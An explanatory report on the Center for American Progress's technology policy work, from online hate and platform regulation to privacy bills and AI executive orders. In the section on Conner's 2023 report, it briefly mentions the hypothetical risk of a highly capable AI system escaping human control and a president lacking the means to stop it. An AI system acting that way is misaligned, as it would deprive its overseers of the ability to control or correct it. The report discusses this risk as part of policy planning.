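# Technology Policy at the Center for American Progress: From Online Platforms to Artificial Intelligence

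## How the Center for American Progress came to have a technology team

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that researches public policy and argues for liberal positions. John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Bill Clinton, founded it in October 2003 to give Democrats a counterpart to the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and other think tanks on the right. In 2024 it took in $37.4 million and spent $48.3 million. A sister organization, the CAP Action Fund, keeps separate finances but shares CAP's address and many of its staff. The two are separate because tax law allows CAP, as a charity, to do only limited lobbying, while the Action Fund's different tax status lets it lobby much more. CAP has had a technology policy team since about 2019. The team began with social media and privacy, and since 2023 has worked mainly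 on artificial intelligence.

People move between CAP and Democratic administrations in both directions. Podesta gave up the chair of CAP's board in December 2013 to join Barack Obama's White House. Neera Tanden, who created the technology team as CAP's president, went to work for Joe Biden in 2021 and has since returned as president. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative watchdog group, cites press counts of at least 70 former CAP employees who joined the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022. Alondra Nelson helped lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before becoming a distinguished senior fellow at CAP, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Joins CAP as Distinguished Senior Fellow*.

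Those connections matter because a think tank has no formal power. Its staff can publish reports, comment on an agency's draft rules, hold events, write to Congress or companies, and join coalitions. In May 2024, for example, CAP wrote to Congress about a privacy bill and co-wrote a letter asking Meta to delay closing CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow social media posts. The team's web page lists both letters.

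What such a letter or report can propose depends on whether Congress, an agency or the president has to act. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can put new duties on companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule can bind companies too, but a statute must give the agency the power to write it, and the agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It is faster than a statute or rule, but it can't give agencies new powers, only direct them to use the ones they have, and the next president can revoke it.

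The most important statute for social media is Section 230, part of a 1996 law. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author, but Section 230 generally blocks a lawsuit that treats Facebook as the publisher of the post. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. In most cases, though, a company can leave a hateful post up or take it down, so anyone who wants a different result has to change the law or persuade the company.

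### Change the Terms

The Center for American Progress (CAP) worked on technology before it had a technology team. For example, it announced Clay Johnson as a senior fellow on government information technology, procurement reform and open data. CAP's best-documented early work on online platforms was with Change the Terms, a coalition that set out in October 2018 to persuade companies to act against organized hate.

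The coalition grew out of the neo-Nazi march in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, where one of the marchers killed a counterprotester, Heather Heyer. The organizers had used Facebook, PayPal and the chat app Discord to plan and pay for the march. Afterward CAP joined the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, and Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, to find out how hate groups used the internet. The three organizations spent nine months on research and interviews, and met officials in Britain, Germany and the European Union.

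In *Curbing Hate Online*, Henry Fernandez (2018) reported CAP's finding that online services gave hate groups anonymity, a wide audience, and ways to draw recruits in gradually and raise money. Before Charlottesville, advertisers on Google and Facebook could target people who identified themselves as racists or antisemites. Fernandez also traced the radicalization of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in a Charleston church, to a Google search for "black on white crime" that returned a racist group's website among its top results.

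In response, the coalition offered model policies that companies could copy into their own rules. Under the central one, a company would forbid customers to use its services for "hateful activities". The coalition defined these as inciting or committing violence, intimidation, harassment, threats or defamation against people because of traits such as race, religion, immigration status, gender identity or disability. The ban would also cover using a service to support such activities elsewhere, including offline. In *Coalition Launches Campaign to Combat Hateful Activity Online*, Karr listed seven categories of policy, the last covering governments, bots and troll campaigns. The model policies applied to payment processors, advertising sellers, event platforms and web hosts as well as social networks. They left out internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast because the coalition did not want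 to limit anyone's access to the web.

Most of the detail concerned enforcement. Fernandez pointed out that nearly every internet company already had rules against hate, but the rules had not stopped it. So the coalition asked companies to use trained moderators who knew the places and histories behind the content they judged, and to test automated filters for bias. It wanted each company to make a senior executive and a board committee responsible for the problem, and to publish enough data for outsiders to see what was working. Users who lost access would be able to appeal to a neutral party. The appeals addressed the serious objection that people can turn anti-hate rules against the groups they are meant to protect. Fernandez cited Rohingya activists in Myanmar who had lost the ability to speak on a platform where they were condemning their persecutors.

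CAP "chose very early not to make a recommendation for government regulation," Fernandez wrote, citing the First Amendment, which severely limits what the government can do about speech but leaves private companies free to set rules for their own services. Companies could ignore a voluntary approach, so the coalition relied on publicity for leverage. CAP's launch release, *Civil Rights, Anti-Hate, Racial Justice and Open Internet Organizations*, said that members would track the major companies and issue report cards, and Karr gave May 2019 as the date for the first one. There was some reason to expect pressure to work, because the ticketing company Eventbrite had cut off hate groups after a campaign of several months by Color of Change, another leading member of the coalition, and two other organizations.

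Fernandez applied this restraint only to hateful content. He saw a central role for legislation and regulation on privacy, competition, political advertising and foreign interference, and said the model policies were no substitute for such rules. CAP soon hired someone to work on those issues full time.

### Tanden hires Conner

The Center for American Progress (CAP) announced its new technology policy team and the team's first vice president, Adam Conner, in an undated press release. The year was probably 2019, because Conner wrote in an op-ed published the same day, *The Case for a Progressive Vision on Tech Policy*, that he had opened Facebook's first Washington office "twelve years ago", and CAP dates that office to 2007.

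Conner was 23 then and ran the office from a laptop in his apartment. He had worked for the House Rules Committee, for a political action committee of Mark Warner, the former governor of Virginia, and for John Kerry's presidential campaign. He spent seven years on Facebook's privacy and public policy team, where he built up its work with politicians and directed its work on elections. He then became a vice president of Brigade, a civic engagement platform that Sean Parker co-founded, and later the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company. In spring 2018 he led a study group at Harvard on how technology companies affect politics.

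Tanden gave three reasons for creating the team: consumers lacked protection, technology companies could sway democracy, and people were being radicalized on platforms. For these reasons, she said, "we as progressives need a bold tech agenda". She presented Conner's years in the industry as a qualification, saying he had seen up close how it needed to change.

Conner acknowledged that when he was younger he had been an evangelist for social media and, like the officials he was courting, had been happy to leave the larger questions about technology companies unanswered. After the 2016 election, he wrote, "it was impossible to not reexamine the role technology had played". He thought the federal government had made the same mistake as the industry's early employees and was falling further behind every day. He still leads the team, according to his Center for American Progress biography.

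### Money from technology companies

CAP had its own ties to the industry. For years it published the names of donors who gave $5,000 or more, sorted into bands by size of gift. The Center for American Progress lists for 2018, 2019 and 2021 place three of the largest technology companies as follows:

| Donor | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5,000–$49,999 | $100,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$499,999 |
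| Google | $50,000–$99,999 | $100,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$499,999 |
| Facebook | $5,000–$49,999 | $100,000–$499,999 | not listed |

Microsoft gave between $100,000 and $499,999 in both 2018 and 2021. Philanthropies built on technology fortunes also gave. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, set up by Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in 2018. Luminate, established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, each gave between $100,000 and $499,999 in 2021. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Advocacy and Omidyar Network Services each gave an amount in the same range to the Center for American Progress Action Fund in 2020.

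These are small sums for an organization of CAP's size. Corporate donors together supplied less than 2 percent of its budget in 2018 and less than 4 percent in 2021, though those figures probably leave out the philanthropies. All three companies in the table moved into a higher band in 2019, when CAP seems to have started the team, but the lists don't include the purpose of any gift. CAP says that its policy work is independent and that corporate donations do not pay for new research.

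A former CAP author has disputed that independence in a case unrelated to technology companies. Yasmine Taeb, who co-wrote a 2015 CAP report on anti-Muslim groups, told *The New York Times* in 2020 that CAP had ordered the authors to cut or drastically revise a chapter on police surveillance of Muslims in New York because of how Michael Bloomberg, a CAP donor and the city's former mayor, would react. CAP officials said the chapter was off topic and called the change an editorial decision.

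Early in 2025 the Center for American Progress (CAP) stopped publishing its donor list, so outsiders can no longer trace its funding this way. CAP said that people in power might target its supporters, and promised to resume publication under an administration that respected the rule of law. Some funders still publish their grants to CAP. The Ford Foundation approved $300,000 in general support in December 2024 and tagged technology as one of the grant's seven topics. The Center for American Progress Action Fund also still reports the broad sources of its money. Its *Our Supporters* attributes 93 percent of the fund's 2025 money to individuals and foundations and the rest to labor unions, with none from corporations.

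### The first year's reports

The pandemic determined what the team worked on first. On April 3, 2020, CAP published a national plan to end the coronavirus crisis, which Conner and Erin Simpson, the team's associate director, wrote with Tanden and others. One of its proposals was to use phones to trace infections. Simpson and Conner developed this proposal for state governments in *Digital Contact Tracing To Contain the Coronavirus*, which CAP published on April 22.

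Their main recommendation was for states to build voluntary apps that kept data on people's own phones, using a standard Apple and Google had announced twelve days earlier. Under that standard, phones near each other exchange random codes over Bluetooth and store them. If a user tests positive and agrees to report it, other phones check that user's codes against the ones they have stored and alert their owners to a match. Because each phone does this check itself, health officials never get a central record of who met whom.

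Simpson and Conner acknowledged that this design would give officials no live map of people's movements. They argued that states couldn't have both such a map and an effective app, because an app could help only if a great many people installed it, and people wouldn't install one they thought was spying on them. In its press summary, *New CAP Report Outlines How State Governments Can Enable Privacy-Protective Digital Contact*, CAP added that each state should appoint an independent privacy and civil rights board, with members from communities already under heavy surveillance.

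Simpson and Conner conceded that nobody had yet shown digital tracing would help, and they wanted it used only alongside mass testing and human contact tracing. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital Contact Tracing for Pandemic Response* (2020) cited their proposal among plans that relied on the technology to reopen the country.

In August, Simpson and Conner turned to social media companies in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*. Platforms had promised to remove false claims about the virus, but the two thought the results were poor. They cited a Reuters Institute study which found that, among sampled posts that fact-checkers had rated false, 59 percent of those on Twitter and 27 percent of those on YouTube were still up, while 24 percent of those on Facebook remained without a warning label. They argued that removing posts one at a time was too slow when the products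 rewarded whatever drew the most attention.

Their best-known idea, a "virality circuit breaker", was modeled on the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices plunge. A platform would detect a coronavirus post that was spreading fast and showed signs of being false, and stop recommending it until someone had reviewed it. People could still post it or send it to friends. Other proposals would slow users down, for example by scanning a draft post and asking the user to reconsider, or by limiting how many people could receive a forwarded message at once. Companies had spent years removing such obstacles, which designers call friction. Conner replied in a Center for American Progress press release that "there are far worse things online than a little user friction". The paper expressed less certainty about how well each measure would work, and told platforms to test different versions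 in case some backfired.

The August report also went further than Change the Terms. Simpson and Conner wrote that the platforms' business models were partly to blame for misinformation and that Congress would have to regulate them. They left the details for later, and the team published a plan for regulation in 2021.

The Center for American Progress' *Results Not Found*, which Simpson and Conner published on October 23, 2020, dealt with the weeks after voting ended in the presidential election, when slow counts of mailed ballots would leave room for false claims of victory. They urged platforms to remove posts that baselessly attacked the legitimacy of the election, including posts by candidates. They thought labels weren't enough because the people spreading such claims wanted to create doubt and didn't need to win an argument. Their case for removal was that once the polls had closed,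 taking down a post could no longer change anyone's vote, so one of the usual reasons for leaving politicians' posts up no longer applied.

Removal requires someone to decide which claims are baseless. Simpson and Conner proposed that platforms agree on a public standard for when a race was over, giving most weight to official counts and the number of ballots still outstanding, and then to calls by professional election desks at news organizations. They acknowledged the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's warning that platforms acting together could become "content cartels" that remove speech without adequate oversight. But they argued that open, shared standards would still be better than what existed, since only weeks before the election no platform had adequate rules for the period.

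YouTube announced its first post-election policies within days of the report. CAP noted this in an update but did not claim credit. Simpson and Conner had asked platforms to stay vigilant until the inauguration on January 20, including during the joint session of Congress that certifies the result. On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol during that session.

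## The 2021 plan for regulating online services

In November 2021, ten months after the attack on the Capitol, the team published the regulatory plan it had put off in 2020. *How To Regulate Tech* (Simpson and Conner 2021) proposed federal rules for nearly every business that operates over the internet, from a two-person app company to Google. The framework described the powers the government should have and left most of the legal wording to Congress.

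### The trouble with suing afterward

The United States had no general law for online services, so the government mostly dealt with abuses by suing companies after the harm was done. Simpson and Conner thought lawsuits took too long and fixed too little. Their main example was the case against Facebook brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. A judge dismissed the case in 2021, and the FTC filed it again. They argued that even if the FTC won and forced Facebook to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, an independent Instagram could keep tracking people and targeting ads as Facebook had. It would probably also be too small for the antitrust bills then before Congress to cover. The FTC lost in November 2025, more than four years after refiling.

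The FTC also had only 40 employees working on data protection, while Ireland's data regulator had about three times as many. Simpson and Conner wanted a regulator that could write rules before a harmful practice spread, as financial regulators can. They still supported antitrust suits, new antitrust laws and a federal privacy law, and designed their own rules to cover what those measures would not.

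The plan's rules would cover online services, defined as services that don't work without the internet. These include app stores, search engines, online shops, cloud computing and internet-connected devices. The definition excludes the internet's core protocols, basic pages that only display text and links, and internet providers such as Comcast.

The definition also named AI services and algorithmic decision-making systems, a year before ChatGPT came out. Simpson and Conner were thinking mainly of discrimination. They cited hiring software that disadvantaged disabled applicants and faulty facial recognition that had led police to arrest innocent people. One rule they imagined would make companies show, before using a machine-learning system, that it did not produce worse results for groups protected by civil rights law. The team later reused several of these ideas for AI.

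Under the plan, Congress would ban some practices outright and set general principles for a regulator to turn into detailed rules. For example, Congress might ban the sale of biometric data, such as face scans, and prohibit "data-extractive practices" in general. If a company then began copying people's photos from websites to build a facial recognition service, the regulator could ban that without waiting for a new law. Simpson and Conner wanted both specific bans and general principles because Congress can't foresee every abuse, while a regulator given only broad principles may fall under the influence of the industry it oversees.

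### A web host, a small app and a search engine

Simpson and Conner divided online services into three tiers: online infrastructure, general online services and gatekeepers. A company's obligations would depend on its tier.

A web host, which rents out the servers that other people's websites run on, could apply to join the infrastructure tier, designed for services that consumers rarely see. If the regulator approved, the host would take on the duties of a common carrier, as a phone company does. It would have to accept any customer with lawful content and charge them all the same price for the same class of service. The regulator could also stop it from trapping customers with high fees for moving their data out, and could set cybersecurity, privacy and environmental standards. In return, the host would get separate protection from liability for what customers post, which would remain even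 if Congress changed Section 230. The rules of the other two tiers would not apply to it. Leaving the infrastructure tier would take at least three years.

It isn't clear how many web hosts would want this bargain. While Section 230 remains in force, an independent host already has much of the protection the plan offers. A large company such as Amazon has a better reason to join, because joining would exempt its cloud business from the gatekeeper rules. Simpson and Conner recognized that incentive and would require such a company to separate its cloud business's data and operations from its other businesses.

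Common carriage also departed from Change the Terms, which had asked web hosts to drop customers who engaged in hateful activities. Under the 2021 plan, a host in the infrastructure tier would have to keep those customers as long as their content was legal. Simpson and Conner acknowledged that this would protect even "heinous but lawful content". But they thought hosts had only blunt tools and no good system of appeals, so the services that people use directly should make decisions about content. They called for more research and debate.

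A small app, such as a sleep tracker, would fall into the general tier by default. Congress would ban services in this tier from anticompetitive practices, civil rights violations, insecure or data-extractive practices, and unfair, deceptive or abusive treatment of users. The app might have to meet a minimum security standard and remove screens designed to trick people into paying or sharing data. Small companies would get no blanket exemption, because Simpson and Conner believed that some of the worst privacy abusers were small. But the regulator could write different rules for different markets, and would have to consider how each rule affected innovation.

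A dominant search engine would owe everything the sleep app owes, plus whatever the regulator required of gatekeepers. An online company would become a gatekeeper by meeting at least three of these four conditions:

| Condition | How a company would meet it |
|---|---|
| Economic size | At least $9 billion in annual US revenue over the last three years, or a market value of at least $90 billion |
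| Market power | A market share of 30 percent or more, or a market value more than twice the cost of replacing its assets |
| Control over access | At least 10,000 US business users and 30 million monthly US users, or a 50 percent share of a market that other markets depend on |
| Durability | Meeting any one of the conditions above in each of the past three years |

A 30 percent share is well below the level at which courts tend to find a monopoly. Simpson and Conner chose it to cover companies that dominate a market alongside a few rivals. They estimated that Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook would meet all four conditions. They also expected Walmart's online marketplace and Microsoft to qualify, but not Netflix, Spotify or Etsy. They meant the numbers as examples that a regulator could update. The test is easier to meet than it looks, because any company that stays above the size threshold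 for three years meets two conditions and needs only one more.

Once the search engine qualified, the regulator could forbid it to rank its own shopping or travel services above competitors', a practice called self-preferencing. It could require the company to disclose more about how its algorithms work, let users take their data to a competitor, and admit government inspectors. It could also order the company to run two businesses as separate divisions, but it could not break the company up. Simpson and Conner reserved that power for Congress and the courts because they thought a regulator might abuse it and would certainly face lawsuits over it.

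### The position on Section 230

Many politicians at the time wanted to fix social media by changing Section 230. Liberals hoped this would reduce disinformation, and conservatives hoped it would stop platforms from suppressing conservative views. Simpson and Conner described the law as "one part of this ecosystem" but "not the whole ballgame", and they neither called for its repeal nor defended it as it stood.

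The 2021 plan argued that the debate over regulating online services grouped too many problems together as "harmful content". It said that nobody expects a single law to deal with harassment, fraud and voter intimidation offline, and that these problems need separate answers online too.

They also expected courts to strike down most direct regulation of speech. Consumer protection, civil rights and competition law were safer, because the government could use them to regulate how a company treats people without deciding which opinions it may carry. For example, a regulator could set standards for how platforms help harassed users, write civil rights rules for the systems that determine who sees an ad, or audit whether a platform follows its own published rules.

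Simpson and Conner wanted better evidence before Congress changed Section 230. Platforms disclosed so little about how they moderated posts that outsiders could not tell what a change would do. A careless change could make web hosting unviable as a business and hurt the speech of marginalized groups. If a problem was severe enough that Congress had to regulate speech itself, they added, the law would survive in court only with overwhelming evidence of harm.

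This approach would leave platforms to decide how to handle many posts that are lawful but false or hateful, as Section 230 does. Simpson and Conner admitted that their tools would not address every problem with online content.

### Which agency?

The plan did not pick a regulator. In *A Technology Policy Framework for Online Services Regulation*, a summary published with the plan, Simpson and Conner (2021) explained that "form should follow function", so the government should decide what the regulator must do before choosing who should do it. Every candidate had a drawback. The FTC knew consumer protection and competition but had too few staff and little recent experience writing rules. The Federal Communications Commission understood common carriers but moved slowly. Agencies inside the Commerce Department would be more exposed to politics when the presidency changed hands. A new agency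 would need a lot of money and political will, though Simpson and Conner thought it might be the better long-term answer.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who had himself proposed a new agency, joined the panel at CAP's event on the plan. CAP's *The Future of Technology Regulation* lists Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as the keynote speaker. She was the lead sponsor of one of the two antitrust bills the team took up next.

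### Two antitrust bills

In June 2022, *Evaluating 2 Tech Antitrust Bills To Restore Competition Online* (Conner and Simpson, 2022) examined two bills that had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee with bipartisan support earlier that year. A vote of the full Senate seemed likely that summer.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, from Klobuchar and the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, would have covered the largest platforms, including Amazon's, Apple's, Google's, Facebook's and Microsoft's. It would have banned them from favoring their own products and services in ways that harmed competition. It also would have stopped them from enforcing their rules selectively to hurt competition, making sellers buy extra services to get good placement, or denying businesses the data that their own sales generated.

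The Open App Markets Act would have applied to app stores with more than 50 million US users, chiefly Apple's and Google's. It would have let people install apps from elsewhere and let developers use other payment systems and tell customers about better prices. Conner and Simpson gave the example of Amazon's Kindle app. Amazon didn't sell e-books in the iPhone version because of Apple's fees, and Apple's rules stopped the app from telling readers to buy them on Amazon's website.

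Companies warned that the bills would make phones and platforms less safe. Google said the Senate bill would hamper its ability to block phishing and malware by default. The bills let a company defend a restriction as necessary for privacy or security, but Apple called the original standard of proof "a nearly insurmountable test", and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also thought it was too strict. In May 2022 Klobuchar loosened it by requiring security measures to be "reasonably tailored" instead of "narrowly tailored". Conner and Simpson thought that struck a fair balance. They conceded that Android phones and Mac computers, which let people install software from anywhere, seemed to have somewhat more malware than iPhones, but they pointed out that Apple managed the risk on Macs. They also expected competition to improve security over time.

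Other critics feared that the Klobuchar bill would hand Americans' data to China. Conner and Simpson called this misleading, because the bill gave a business access only to data from its own dealings on the platform. It also let platforms refuse any business that the Chinese government controlled.

The objection they found hardest to dismiss was about content moderation. If YouTube banned a conspiracy theorist such as Alex Jones, and Jones said it had enforced its rules unfairly, he could not sue under the Klobuchar bill. The Justice Department, the FTC or a state attorney general would have to bring the case and prove both that YouTube had treated similar users differently and that the ban had materially harmed competition. YouTube could still argue that it had acted to protect users' safety.

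Conner and Simpson judged the risk of such a case succeeding to be low but "not zero", because some federal judges had become more ideological. Requiring a public official to bring the case offers limited protection, because state attorneys general are often politicians with views on content moderation. Texas and Florida had just passed laws to limit it. But Conner and Simpson argued that an attorney general who wanted to limit moderation would find it easier to work with the state legislature than to stretch an antitrust law. They also thought advertisers would keep pressing platforms to remove hateful posts.

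CAP endorsed both bills, concluding that none of these risks outweighed lower fees, more choice and fairer treatment for small businesses. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2023, without a vote on the Senate floor.

### The case for large companies

Four months before CAP published its plan, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, made a broader case against this kind of regulation. In *Anticorporate Progressivism*, Atkinson (2021) argued that large companies drive innovation, employ half of private-sector workers and make the country more competitive, so holding them back would slow growth and lower wages. Atkinson accepted that government should regulate business, but wanted it to treat companies the same regardless of size. He thought many progressives had made shrinking big companies a goal in itself, and were using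 popular causes such as privacy to disguise it.

That charge doesn't fit CAP's general tier, which would apply to companies of every size. It fits the gatekeeper tier better, since one of that tier's four conditions is size alone. Conner and Simpson defended special rules for gatekeepers by arguing that a company controlling access to customers can do damage that a small one can't. They had given the example of Diapers.com in the 2021 plan. Amazon cut its diaper prices by more than 30 percent, covered the losses with money from its other businesses, and forced the smaller retailer into a sale.

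The two sides disagreed most about innovation. Atkinson saw large companies as its main source, while Conner and Simpson believed that dominant ones discouraged new competitors. As evidence, they cited TikTok, the only recent challenger in social media, which had grown in China out of reach of the American giants and then spent heavily on advertising to enter the US market. But the example also partly supports Atkinson's view, because it shows that a newcomer with enough money could beat the incumbents without any new law.

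### Privacy bills in 2024 and 2025

The 2021 plan also called for a federal privacy law with strict limits on how companies use personal data. In April 2024, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a draft of one, the American Privacy Rights Act.

In a May 20 letter about the draft, CAP made a narrow request. The draft allowed public-interest research only with data that companies had already collected and stripped of identifying details. CAP feared that this would keep outsiders from studying what platforms do, and asked for the more generous wording of a 2022 bill. It wrote on behalf of 15 researchers and organizations, and the signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology and Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle (Center for American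 Progress, 2024).

A new draft came out two days later. Nicole Alvarez wrote in *CAP Authors Letter Addressing Public Interest Research* that the draft adopted the letter's recommendations, and CAP later said that the committee had removed the restriction to de-identified data. The timing makes it hard to tell how much the letter influenced the draft, since congressional staff may already have been revising the text.

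The bill failed anyway. According to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, McMorris Rodgers dropped the bill's civil rights provision to satisfy some Republicans, which reduced support for it among Democrats and civil society groups. Word also came out that Republican leaders would not take it up.

In February 2025 House Republicans started over with a working group that had no Democratic members, and asked for public comments. Center for American Progress' *Response to the House Energy & Commerce Privacy Working Group Request* (2025) listed four protections that any federal privacy law should contain:

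- **Data minimization.** Companies could collect only what they need to provide what a customer asked for, and would have to delete it afterward. A news site could not demand a reader's full date of birth.
- **Narrow exceptions.** Companies could share data with the police only under a warrant or other valid legal process, and could not sell or volunteer it to the government. Researchers working in the public interest would have their own exception.
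- **A universal opt-out.** People could refuse targeted advertising and the sale of sensitive data everywhere with one browser setting, and companies would have to obey it.
- **Bans on some uses of AI.** CAP named automated firing, real-time biometric surveillance and social scoring.

CAP said that large technology companies had consistently opposed strong rules of this kind. Most of its evidence came from trade associations. CAP explained that it treated them as speaking for their members because the companies seldom took public positions themselves. It also noted that Microsoft had long supported a federal privacy law. Google had endorsed data minimization, but its version let each company judge what was necessary and set no limit on how long it could keep data.

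The last protection came with a condition about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the Center for American Progress' *4 Protections Congress Must Include in Federal Privacy Law*, Alvarez insisted that states stay free to restrict harmful AI systems, especially when Congress failed to act. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, later introduced the SECURE Data Act. According to R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law*, the bill includes data minimization and some opt-out rights but would also preempt state privacy laws.

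## The 2023 call for an executive order on AI

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can answer questions and write text on almost any subject. It became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. In April 2023, the team made AI its main subject and took its proposals to the president.

Alondra Nelson, by then a fellow at CAP, had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT. The Blueprint set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, and protect people's data. People should know when a system is affecting them, and be able to opt out and reach a human. But the Blueprint was not binding, so companies and federal agencies could ignore it.

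In *AI Is Having a Moment*, published by the Center for American Progress on April 11, 2023, Nelson responded to a March open letter in which prominent researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Nelson wrote that "we must start to act rather than pause", and that using existing laws was sometimes the fastest way to act. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had already declared that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applied to automated hiring. Italy had used the European Union's data protection law to ban ChatGPT until OpenAI explained how it handled personal data. Nelson conceded that existing laws might not cover newer problems, such as chatbots that defame people, and wanted Congress to give the president more tools against the most serious risks.

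### Conner's report

Two weeks later, on April 25, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Conner, 2023) called on Biden to issue an executive order at once. Conner, the former Facebook employee, had "a sense of déjà vu" because companies were again releasing a powerful technology into a society that wasn't ready for it, and the government again had no adequate response. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*, Conner said the country could not allow "another age of self-regulation". One large difference from social media was that some of the people building AI were themselves asking for regulation and warning of catastrophe.

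Conner had three objections to the pause. Competing companies were unlikely to stop. A pause would not address the full range of harms, some of which existing systems were already causing. It would also be of little use without a plan for what to do next. The first objection applies only to a voluntary pause, but the open letter had also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop. Conner did not discuss that option.

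The 2021 plan for online services had depended on Congress. Conner still wanted legislation, but pointed out that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. He expected it to regulate AI only once, if ever, so the law would have to be broad enough to last. The president could act sooner, but each recommendation had to rely on an existing presidential or agency power.

The most direct of these is the president's authority over the White House staff and federal agencies. Conner proposed a White House council on AI to coordinate the agencies and draft legislation. He also wanted Biden to make the Blueprint binding on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would submit a plan within 90 days and carry it out by 2024. Agencies already had a starting point, because an order that Donald Trump signed in December 2020 required them to list the ways they used AI.

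Conner also wanted agencies to assess all their AI tools and publish summaries of the results. The assessments would follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding and managing the risks of AI. Biden could use the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which governs federal purchasing, to require the same assessments from federal contractors and subcontractors, but not from companies with no federal business.

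To reach those companies, Conner proposed using powers that agencies already had by law. Every agency would publish a list of its powers over AI and a plan for using them. If nursing homes began using AI to set staffing levels, for example, the agency that regulates them might need to update its safety rules. Conner also wanted Biden to amend Executive Order 12866, which has governed the review of new federal regulations since 1993. Agencies would then have to explain how each new regulation applied to AI. A rule protecting Medicare patients from discrimination, for instance, would have to state whether it covered the AI tools their doctors used.

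Under his other main recommendations, the new council would work with economic officials on a national plan for job losses. It would also join the White House Competition Council, which Biden had created in 2021, in investigating the AI market, including AI developers' dependence on a few large cloud companies.

The National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy would prepare for "potentially existential threats", such as a highly capable AI system that escaped human control. Conner worried that a president might have no clear legal way to stop such a system, since both Trump and Biden had struggled to act against TikTok even though it was foreign-owned. He asked officials to set out the president's options and identify any new powers Congress should grant. The Commerce Department would study how to track the chips and large computing clusters that companies use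 to train advanced AI, possibly by licensing them or building security features into the chips.

### Comparison with Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, six months after Conner's report. The order assigned more than 100 actions to over 50 federal bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The table compares Conner's main recommendations with the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

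| Conner's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A White House AI council with three co-chairs | A White House AI Council with one chair, the deputy chief of staff for policy | Adopted |
| The Blueprint binding on all AI that agencies use | Minimum practices, drawn partly from the Blueprint, for agency AI that affects people's rights or safety | Adopted in another form |
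| NIST-based assessments of AI used by agencies and contractors | Minimum practices drawn partly from the NIST framework, with matching terms in contracts for AI that agencies buy | Adopted in another form |
| A published list of every agency's existing authority over AI, with a plan for using it | Specific tasks for some agencies and encouragement for independent ones, but no general list | Adopted in another form |
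| An analysis of AI in every new regulation | No such requirement | Absent |
| A national plan for job losses | Reports on AI's effects on the labor market and on support for displaced workers | Adopted in another form |
| An inquiry into competition in AI, involving the White House Competition Council | An instruction to agencies to promote competition, with no task for the Competition Council | Adopted in another form |
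| A review of the president's options against potentially existential threats | A national security memorandum, a study of weapons risks, and reports from developers of powerful models | Adopted in another form |
| A study of tracking chips and computing clusters | Mandatory reports on large clusters, but no tracking of chips | Adopted in another form |

Some proposals listed as "adopted in another form" match Biden's policy only loosely. Conner wanted agencies to apply the whole Blueprint to all their AI. Biden instead told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for the uses most likely to hurt people. The practices included checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and letting them appeal to a human being. AI in national security systems was exempt. The budget office's guidance, issued in March 2024, kept much of the Blueprint's substance but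 applied it to fewer systems.

The order followed Conner's proposal less closely on contractors. The proposal would have required them to assess any AI they used, while the order dealt with the AI that agencies bought. The order merely encouraged the Federal Trade Commission and other independent agencies, over which presidents have traditionally had less control, to use their powers.

Biden's order went further than Conner had asked on the most powerful models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure supplies for national defense, to demand information from AI companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about its plans, security measures and safety test results. The Congressional Research Service cited researchers who estimated that no model had yet passed that threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters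 had to report their location and capacity. Conner had asked only for a study of tracking such clusters, and had not proposed mandatory reports on safety tests.

### Did CAP influence the order?

CAP had access to the White House. Neera Tanden, its former president, was already working there when Conner published the report, and the next month Biden chose her as his domestic policy adviser. The order gave the domestic policy adviser a seat on the new AI council. Conner had wanted the Domestic Policy Council, which Tanden ran, to be one of the three co-chairs, but Biden gave the chair to someone else. The order does not mention CAP.

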